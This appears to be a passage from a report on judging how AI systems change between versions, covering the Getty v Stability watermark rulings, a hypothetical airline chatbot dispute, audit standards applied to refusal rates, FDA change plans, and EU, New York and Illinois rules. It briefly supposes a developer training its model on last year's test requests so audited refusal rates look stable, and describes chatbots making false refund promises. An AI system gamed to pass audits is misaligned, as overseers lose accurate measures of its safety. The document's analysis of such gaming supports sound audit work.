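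Finding no watermarks in 4,000 pictures helped Stability little because, by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.075%, even if the pictures were independent. By October 2022, users of DreamStudio, Stability's website for generating pictures, had made more than 170 million pictures, according to the company's founder. At a rate just under 0.075%, about 127,000 of them would have had a watermark. The limit is higher in practice because the 4,000 pictures came from only 1,000 prompts, so they were not independent.

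Getty needed one picture for each model version and trade mark, and Stability had not argued that the court should excuse a trivial number. With so many users, even a rare failure is almost certain to have happened to somebody. Getty could therefore succeed on part of its claim without estimating a failure rate. Proving what happened to one particular person is much harder with the same data.

### Which version made the picture

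Getty also had 26 pictures with its watermark that members of the public had made. Unlike the experiments, these showed real use, but only six were identified with a specific version because most people who post a picture online don't say which version they used.

The judge used dates to work out which models had made some of the other pictures. Pictures from 27 August 2022 had to come from one of the v1 models Stability had released five days earlier, because there was no later version yet. She accepted pictures from 1 October for the same reason. She would not attribute later pictures to a model when v1.5, which was no longer part of the case, could have made them. She also refused to guess that a picture came from "v1.x or v2.x", because Stability had trained v2.0 from scratch on a new dataset and evidence about one series was not reliable evidence about the other. She did not accept a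 picture from 28 August because the person who sent it to Getty had mentioned Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney together, so a different company's model might have made it.

Getty offered a picture of a steampunk musician as its only public picture from SD XL. The picture was dated 4 March 2023, more than a month before Stability released the first SD XL model. It came from an internal discussion in which employees worried about launching a model that produced Getty watermarks and said that colleagues were removing watermarked pictures from the training data. Smith found that a development version had made the picture, so it was not evidence of how the released model behaved.

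Without that discussion, the removal would have been hard to establish. Stability did not say in its published description of SD XL how it had filtered its data. Brox said that he would assume the filtering had improved but did not know. The internal messages supported his assumption. They also included a rough rate from July 2022, before the first public release, when an employee wrote that watermarks appeared in architectural pictures "maybe once every 20-25 instances". Records made at the time can therefore fill gaps that later tests can't, though this estimate is informal and covers one kind of picture from an unreleased model.

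Smith accepted that if a version produced watermarks for users abroad, it would have done so for users in the UK, since nobody suggested that the model worked differently there. She also accepted that users of different versions would write similar prompts. A picture of Donald Trump made with v1.5 showed that a real user had typed "news photo", and she inferred that some UK users of v1.2, v1.3, v1.4 and v2.1 had done so too and had got a Getty watermark. But she never assumed that one version's output showed what a different version would produce. For "vector art", the experiments had produced iStock watermarks only from v1.2, v1.3 and v1.4, so she made findings only for those three.

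A separate set of Getty's experiments had produced four watermarked pictures from SD XL 1.0 and v1.6. They did not help Getty, because it had again used copied or reworded captions as prompts, and in one case a prompt containing its own name.

The court's findings were correspondingly narrow. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says the court found "limited" and "historic" instances of infringement under two sections of the Trade Marks Act and rejected a third claim. *Stability AI defeats Getty Images copyright claims*, by Stability's solicitors, Bird & Bird, adds that the infringement findings concerned early versions of the model.

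Getty also originally claimed that some of Stable Diffusion's pictures copied its photographs. By the end of the trial, Stability had blocked the prompts that produced those pictures, and Getty dropped that part of its claim because the block had given it most of what it could have won. A later safeguard can thus remove the need for a court order against future copying, but it doesn't show that the earlier version was harmless.

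### Testing a 2026 chatbot to prove what a 2024 chatbot did

The same reasoning applies to the passenger at the start of this section. Suppose she says the airline's bot told her in March 2024 that she could cancel a non-refundable ticket within a week for a refund, and she has a screenshot. In November 2026 her expert types the question from the screenshot into the current bot 200 times, and the bot makes the false promise 12 times. This example is invented, and a real court's reaction would depend on the facts, but the questions it would ask are fairly predictable.

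A judge would want to know which version gave the answers. The passenger's expert tested the model, system prompt, refund tool and filters of November 2026. If the airline has changed models since 2024, the expert's estimate that the bot makes the promise about 6% of the time (95% interval roughly 3.5% to 10%) describes the 2026 version, and the interval does not account for differences between the two versions. In a US court, the airline would argue that the expert hadn't reliably applied the method to the facts of the case and that the test conditions were not substantially similar to those in 2024. It would probably succeed unless the expert had some evidence linking the two versions.

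The expert could look for that link in versions that still exist. If the airline had kept working copies from 2023 and 2025, and both made the false promise about as often as today's bot, the missing 2024 version probably did too. This inference is stronger if the versions share a model or a system prompt. In Stability's case, v1.2 continued the training of v1.1, but v2.0 was trained from scratch. A court would want the same kind of history for the bot.

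The airline can make the same mistake in the other direction. If its expert asks the current bot 2,000 times and it never makes the promise, the airline has shown only that the current bot handles this question well, because it may have fixed the fault in 2025. Similarly, the clean results for SD XL did not show that the early versions of Stable Diffusion were free of the problem.

The judge would also ask how the expert worded the question. Using the question from the passenger's screenshot avoids the objection that defeated most of Getty's prompts. If the expert had tried 40 wordings and reported only the one that worked best, the 6% would be nearly meaningless as a rate, so the expert should disclose every attempt. Earlier messages in the conversation matter too, because a bot that has just been told about a death in the family may answer a refund question differently.

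Finally, the judge would ask what the 6% is supposed to prove. Even if the 2024 bot had that rate, the rate alone would not make it more likely than not that this passenger received the false promise, since 94 times in 100 she would not have. But if 1,000 people had asked the question, at least one of them would almost certainly have received it, and even at a rate of 0.1% the probability would be 63%. For her own claim, the passenger could use the test to rebut an airline that says its bot could never have written what is in the screenshot.

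The screenshot is then the main evidence, and the parties dispute whether it is genuine. The US committee has a working draft of a rule for evidence that someone may have fabricated with AI. Under the draft, the airline would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the screenshot was fabricated. If it did, the passenger would have to show that the screenshot is more likely than not genuine. The committee has not proposed the rule, partly because the problem still seems rare. Baker Botts reports that 15 of 931 surveyed judges had faced such a challenge.

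| Evidence | What it could help to prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger's screenshot | What the bot told her | The airline may say that she altered it or left out earlier messages |
| The airline's log of her conversation | What the bot told her, and which version she used | The airline may have deleted it |
| Logs of other customers' refund questions from March 2024 | How often that version made the promise in real use | Other customers may have asked differently |
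| 200 questions to a restored copy of the March 2024 bot | How often that version made the promise with her wording | The provider may have retired the model, and the restored copy may lack hidden parts |
| 200 questions to today's bot | That today's bot can make the promise | It needs separate evidence about 2024 |

### Keeping an old version as evidence

Whoever kept the records can run the strongest tests in the table. In the US, a party that reasonably expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic information that a party loses because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it. If the information can't be replaced, a judge can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the information, the judge can tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable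 to the party that lost it.

Saving a chatbot's conversation is not always enough, because an expert who wants to know how often the bot made a mistake needs to run it. If an airline rents the model, the expert can run it only if the provider still makes it available, and two or six months' notice of a model's retirement is short compared with the length of a lawsuit. Getty, for example, issued its claim in January 2023 and exchanged its notices of experiments 23 months later.

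Those experiments were easier because the weights of v1 and v2 were public, so anyone could still download and run them after Stability stopped offering them through its own servers. Stability never published the weights of version 1.6, so the experts could test it only through Stability's servers, which still offered it. If Stability had withdrawn that version in 2024, Getty would have had to ask the court for access or rely on old pictures.

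A party that learns its provider is about to retire a model can ask for an extension or dedicated access. If neither is possible, the two sides could agree on a test, as Getty and Stability agreed on the sample of users' prompts, and run it while the model is still available, so that they are at least arguing about the same version. They would agree on the questions, the number of attempts and the settings in advance, and let both sides' experts watch.

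## How auditors and regulators treat comparisons over time

Auditors and regulators see the same organisations repeatedly, so they routinely compare one period with another. Financial auditors have the most developed method. If a company reports that its wage bill rose from $8 million to $10 million, the auditor uses the number of staff and their pay to estimate what the bill should have been, then investigates any large difference from the reported figure.

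An auditor compares a company's reported figure, such as $10 million, with earlier years to find out whether the figure is correct, not whether the company had a better year. A surprising score from an AI developer raises both questions, because the developer may have measured or reported it wrongly, or the system may really have changed.

### The steps of an analytical procedure

Auditors call a comparison over time an analytical procedure. The international standard is ISA 520, and AUASB's *ASA 520 Analytical Procedures* (2021) is the Australian version, which conforms to it. The US equivalent is *AS 2305*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. The international and US standards both rest on the premise that relationships among figures continue unless something is known to have changed them. The US standard lists unusual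 events, accounting changes, business changes, random fluctuations and misstatements as examples of what can change them. For an AI test, a new grader is like an accounting change and a new refusal policy is like a business change.

The steps in these standards carry over well to AI, though the standards weren't written for it. In an invented example, a developer sends its model the same 1,000 harmful requests every year. Last year's model refused 960 (96%), and this year's refused 910 (91%). An auditor has to check the claim in the developer's annual report that safety "remained stable".

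The auditor first works out what result to expect, starting from last year's and adjusting it for known changes. In this case, the developer's policy documents show that it now wants the model to give general advice in response to 30 requests about self-harm, all of which the model refused last year. The expected result is therefore 930 refusals, or 93%, and only two of the five percentage points lost need an explanation.

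Next, the auditor judges whether the data behind this expectation are reliable, considering whether they came from outside the company, whether the people who produced them were independent of the people responsible for the result, and whether the data were audited last year. The Australian standard adds comparability, which for an AI system would include whether the harness, the grader and the date in the prompt were the same in both years. Under the US standard, auditors should also check that the underlying data are complete. That check would have been useful before the 40% fall in Tesla crashes was published, because the mileage records were incomplete.

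An auditor's expectation must not come from the result it is supposed to check. PCAOB's *Substantive Analytical Procedures* calls this "circular auditing", and the US board proposed banning it in June 2024. Suppose the auditor asks how many refusals the new policy removed, and the developer counts the requests that last year's model refused and this year's model answered. If the auditor used that count as the expectation, it would match the actual fall in refusals almost exactly, whatever caused the fall. The auditor should instead use the policy to count the requests it affects, before looking at the new results.

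The auditor also decides how large a difference to accept without investigating. This depends on how much a wrong figure would matter and how much assurance the auditor needs. The limit falls as the risk rises, so it should be lower for weapons than for spam. In this example, the auditor accepts a difference of up to 15 requests in the total and up to four in the weapons category.

Neither standard gives a formula for this limit, and a limit set only by risk can be too small to be useful. If an unchanged model's weapons score varies by six requests between runs, a limit of four will cause many false alarms. The remedy is a more precise test, because a higher limit would allow the losses that most worry the auditor.

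### Finding the gap and explaining it

Auditors usually detect more with detailed expectations than with broad ones, because gains in one place can hide losses in another. The US standard therefore treats monthly figures as generally more effective than annual ones, and figures for each location as more effective than company-wide totals. An auditor of an AI system can likewise set a separate expectation for each category of request.

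| Category | Requests | Refused last year | Expected this year | Refused this year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 200 | 196 | 196 | 168 | −28 |
| Fraud | 300 | 288 | 288 | 291 | +3 |
| Self-harm | 200 | 190 | 160 | 164 | +4 |
| Cybercrime | 300 | 286 | 286 | 287 | +1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 960 | 930 | 910 | −20 |

The total is 20 requests short, which is over the limit, and most of the problem is in one category. Refusals of weapons requests fell from 98% to 84%, and a fall that large on 200 requests is very unlikely to be due to chance. Refusals in the self-harm category also fell from last year, but the auditor would expect that under the new policy.

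The auditor then asks the developer for an explanation and looks for evidence for or against it. Suppose the developer says that its new grader is stricter and counts a reply as a refusal only if it contains no information at all. This is doubtful, because a stricter grader should also have lowered the refusal counts in the other categories. The auditor can test the explanation by running the new grader on last year's saved replies. If it finds only 170 refusals among the weapons replies, where the old grader found 196, the change of grader accounts for 26 of the 28 missing refusals. If it finds 195, the grader isn't the cause, and the auditor should run both models again under the same conditions.

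Even an honest company's explanation can be incomplete, so auditors have good reason to check further. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic's first public reply included two changes that could have reduced the model's thinking, but not the bug that was deleting its reasoning at the time. If nobody can explain a difference, the US standard requires other tests and treats the difference as a possible sign of a higher risk of misstatement.

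Analytical procedures also have limits that matter more for AI than for wages. They work best with large volumes of predictable transactions in a stable environment, and AI products change every few weeks. Under the US standard, this kind of evidence alone is unlikely to be sufficient where the risk of misstatement is significant. Analytical procedures are also poor at detecting fraud, because managers who adjust the figures can also adjust the relationships that the auditor relies on. For example, a developer could train its model on last year's test requests until it refused the expected 93% of them. The results in every category could match expectations too, so the auditor would find nothing to investigate unless the model was tested on new requests.

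When a company changes an accounting policy, it generally has to restate the earlier year's figures on the new basis so that readers can compare the two years. METR did something similar when it re-estimated older models' time horizons on its new task suite. But AI developers have no general duty to re-score older systems when they change a grader or a test.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

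An AI developer's refusal rate isn't a financial statement, so an accountant who gives an opinion on it would normally work under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on non-financial information. The standard, available in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), distinguishes two levels of assurance.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and gives an opinion in positive form, such as "in our opinion, the developer measured the refusal rate in accordance with the stated method". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and gives a conclusion in negative form, stating that nothing came to the auditor's attention that suggested a material misstatement.

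In the refusal example, an auditor giving limited assurance might interview the test team, read its documentation and compare this year's figures with last year's. An auditor giving reasonable assurance would also have to understand the developer's controls over how it produces the figure and check that it has put them in place. The auditor might then run the test again and have people re-mark a sample of the replies. An auditor who finds a sign of misstatement has to investigate further, even in a limited assurance engagement.

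A change in the level of assurance can distort a comparison between years. Suppose a limited review in 2026 finds nothing wrong and a reasonable-assurance audit in 2027 finds that staff left failed runs out of the results. This doesn't show that the developer's practices got worse, because the second auditor looked harder and may have found a problem that already existed in 2026. This is an example of the instrumentation threat, since the audit is the measuring instrument and it changed between years. Readers who compare two audit reports therefore need to know how much work each auditor did.

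### Why the criteria come first

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor must establish that the criteria, the benchmarks used for the measurement, are suitable before accepting an engagement. The criteria have to be relevant to the people who will use the report, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. Vague expectations don't qualify, so an auditor couldn't give assurance that a model "is safe" but could give it for a precisely defined refusal rate.

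Suppose that 40 of the 90 requests the model didn't refuse received a partial answer with a warning. The refusal rate is 95% if partial answers count as refusals and 91% if they don't. Either definition could be defensible, as the disagreement over GPT-5's "safe-completions" showed. But a developer that chooses after seeing the results can pick the definition that hides the fall in the refusal rate, so the auditor needs the definition before the results are known and has to see it applied to both years' replies.

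Under the standard, an auditor also may not agree to change the terms of an engagement without a reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence obtained before the change. If the developer asked to drop the weapons category after the auditor had found the 28 missing refusals, the auditor would still have to take that finding into account.

A company can also mislead by choosing a narrow subject. It might ask for assurance only on how well its model refuses plainly worded harmful requests, even though the model had become much easier to trick with disguised ones. The standard allows an engagement to cover part of a larger subject, but suggests that the auditor consider whether the company is leaving out more significant matters with less favourable results.

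ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria but doesn't provide them for AI. No widely accepted auditing standard yet sets out how to compare AI test results from different years, so each auditor and developer has to decide which tests, margins and reference models to use.

### Medical devices that change after approval

US medical-device law comes closest to a worked-out system for comparing AI versions. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Applying each time is slow for software that its makers want to retrain every few months. Since 2022 the law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device and, if the FDA authorises the plan, make the changes in it without applying again.

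The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) reissues its December 2024 guidance on these plans. The details below come from the December 2024 text. According to a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), in the reissued version the FDA still asks for acceptance criteria, statistical plans and proof that the other specifications don't get worse.

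A plan lists the specific changes, describes how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria before it has the results. If a retrained model fails them, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. The guidance allows another test if an investigation shows that the failure had nothing to do with the plan, such as a broken scanner. This exception needs careful oversight because each extra test is another chance to pass by luck. A device whose performance has dropped by exactly the non-inferiority margin (the largest acceptable loss) has about a 2.5% chance of passing one test and about a 7% chance of passing at least one of three.

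The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The table uses invented figures to show why both comparisons are needed. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the device correctly identifies, and the margin is two points.

| Version | Sensitivity | Change from the last version | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
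| Original | 95.0% | | |
| First update | 93.5% | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Second update | 92.0% | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| Third update | 90.5% | −1.5 | −4.5 |

Each update is within the margin when compared with the previous version, yet the device ends up 4.5 points worse. Statisticians who study drug trials call this "biocreep". Comparing each update with the original detects the decline at the second update. But comparing only with the original would miss a drop that follows an improvement. If a device improves from 90% to 95% and then falls to 91%, it is still better than the original but four points worse than the version its users just had. The airline from earlier sections could apply the same rule to its bot by keeping the first approved version and the latest one, and comparing each update with both.

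The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will check that an improvement in one area doesn't cause an unacceptable loss in another. One example in the text is software that warns hospital staff when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants fewer false alarms, which it could easily get by making the software less sensitive. The plan therefore requires false alarms to fall significantly while sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

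In a variation on this example, the retrained software unexpectedly becomes able to predict instability before it starts. The existing plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability, even though it is an improvement.

### Using the same test data again

A manufacturer that updates its device every few months may want to test each version on the same patients because this makes versions easier to compare. But the test gradually becomes less useful as developers learn which cases the software gets wrong. The FDA asks manufacturers to keep test data away from the people developing the software and, if they plan to reuse it, to explain how they will prevent this kind of learning.

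The bias can be large even if nobody cheats. Suppose a team retrains its software 20 times, and every version has a true sensitivity of 90%. On a test with 400 patients who have the condition, chance moves each score by about 1.5 points. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 93% on average. If the team reports this score, it will claim a three-point improvement that doesn't exist. It can avoid this by choosing a version on separate data and running the sequestered test only on that version.

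Old test data can also go out of date as scanners, treatments and patients change, so the FDA asks how manufacturers will add to or replace the data. But new patients may be easier or harder to diagnose, so the manufacturer has to run both the old and new versions of the software on them. The FDA asks, too, whether the "reference standard", the method for deciding which patients truly have the condition, has changed since the original authorisation. If a panel of three doctors replaces a single doctor, the device's score can change even if the software does not.

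Some plans allow updates that differ between hospitals. The national rate of missed diagnoses would then combine results from many versions, and a rise after an update might come from hospitals that never received it. It therefore helps that the FDA asks manufacturers how they will track adverse events for different updates and show users which version produced a result. It also asks whether they could return devices to an earlier version.

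The FDA's guidance is not binding, but a plan it has authorised is. A manufacturer that departs from its plan can be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, which is illegal. The FDA can hold manufacturers to these comparisons because it reviews the plan before the change is made, and few other AI systems face similar oversight.

### The European Union's test for a changed system

The EU AI Act also distinguishes planned from unplanned changes. It requires systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or education, to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements, and to undergo a new one after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that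 the provider set out in advance in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

A provider can hardly tell whether an unplanned update affected compliance without comparing the system before and after it. The EU AI Act gives some basis for the comparison, because it requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. But it sets no general margin for an acceptable loss and doesn't prescribe how to make the comparison. If a recruitment system's accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, the provider has to judge whether the system still complies.

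The EU AI Act puts duties on the providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. A company that modifies another provider's model can become a provider itself. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this generally happens if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. This threshold is easy to check, but it doesn't measure how much the model's behaviour changed. Removing a model's refusals, for example, can take very little computing power.

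The EU's 2025 code of practice for the most advanced models, which developers can choose to sign, allows less extensive safety work for a model that is at least as safe as a reference model that has already been through the full process. Among other conditions, the newer model's scores on relevant capability benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. This is a kind of non-inferiority test, but the code sets no number for "negligible", so a developer with a small, noisy test could dismiss a real increase in a dangerous capability.

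### Annual bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires repeated audits but not comparisons between them. Employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often.

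The impact ratio can improve while the group it is meant to protect does worse. In this invented example, the tool rejects more women in the second year, but their impact ratio rises because the tool also rejects many more men.

| Audit | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| Second year | 40% | 36% | 0.90 |

This might be a real improvement in fairness, but the ratio doesn't show why it changed. The employer might have advertised a different job, attracted different applicants, raised the pass mark or bought a new version of the tool. The change could also be due to chance. If 100 men and 100 women applied each year, the 95% interval for the first ratio alone would run from about 0.59 to 1.09. To find out whether the tool itself became fairer, an auditor would have to run the old and new versions on the same applications,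 which the law doesn't require.

### Illinois and the audit of frontier developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to put safety and reporting duties on the largest AI developers. Unlike the other two, it requires an independent third party to audit each developer's compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Earlier frameworks mostly relied on developers' own disclosures, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

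Illinois's SB 315 applies to "frontier" models, the most capable AI models. Their developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and update it annually. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, they must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and the law sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Nobody will therefore be able to compare two years of these audits before 2029.

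The law firm Akerman, writing before the governor signed the bill, described the audit as a check on whether developers follow their own stated protocols. Each developer is therefore judged against a framework that it writes and revises itself. Suppose a developer promises to run 2,000 tests for dangerous biological advice in 2028 and does so, then promises 500 in 2029 and runs those too. It could pass both audits, and someone who compared the two reports would see no change, although the developer ran three quarters fewer tests.

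An auditor could deal with this by reporting every change to the framework and checking the 2029 practices against both the 2028 framework and the new one. This is equivalent to restating last year's accounts. To check claims about the models, the auditor would also need access to last year's model, or at least its saved replies.

Hiring the same auditor every year helps with consistency, since the auditor knows how last year's test worked, but it can also threaten the auditor's independence. The accountants' code of ethics lists familiarity, self-interest and self-review among such threats. An auditor that helped design the 2028 tests would be reviewing its own work in 2029, and might be slow to admit that the first result was wrong.

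### Has AI doubled the speed of AI research?

Some frameworks contain thresholds that are before-and-after claims. One threshold in Anthropic's framework is that AI has caused a sustained twofold speed-up of the company's research. The concern behind such a threshold is that AI systems could speed up their own development faster than people can make them safe. Showing that research now moves twice as fast wouldn't establish that the threshold has been met, because AI has to be the cause.

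Anthropic would need the pace its research would have had without AI, which nobody can observe. Call the earlier pace *A*, the current pace *B* and the missing one *C*. Then

*B* / *A* = (*B* / *C*) × (*C* / *A*).

*B*/*C* is the speed-up from AI, and *C*/*A* is the effect of everything else, such as added staff and computing power. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 10 points a year (*A*) and now rises by 22 (*B*). If extra staff and computers alone would have raised the pace to 15 (*C*), AI has made research about 1.5 times as fast, which is below the threshold even though the pace has more than doubled. But progress may also get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. If the index now rises by 16 points a year and would have risen by only 8 without AI, then AI has doubled the pace, although the published trend has risen by 60%.

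Whether a trend is steady or steeper therefore can't show which side of the threshold a developer is on. The trend also depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR's move to a new task suite made progress since 2023 look about a quarter faster.

Another approach starts from how much faster people work with AI. This needs care, because a researcher who writes code four times as fast doesn't do research four times as fast. If coding takes half of the researcher's time and nothing else changes, the whole job speeds up by

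1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6.

Even if coding took no time, the speed-up would only reach 2. This calculation could understate the effect, because researchers may switch to projects that need more code or run experiments they wouldn't have tried before. It could also overstate the effect if they spend the saved time waiting for computers to become free.

Staff estimates of their own speed-up are weak evidence. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by 20%. The tools dated from early 2025 and were far weaker than today's, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to AI's effect now. But the gap between belief and measurement is a reason for auditors to treat staff surveys like a manager's explanation, which needs support from other evidence.

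A developer could get better evidence by randomly choosing some tasks for its staff to do without AI, and could repeat this each year with similar tasks to see whether the effect lasts. The tasks done without AI would cause longer delays as AI became more useful. The experiment would also miss some of AI's effects on the company as a whole, such as ideas that the model contributed months earlier. There is no agreed way to turn task-level results into a figure for the pace of research, so an auditor who had to judge whether a developer had crossed a twofold threshold would first have to agree with the developer on what to measure.
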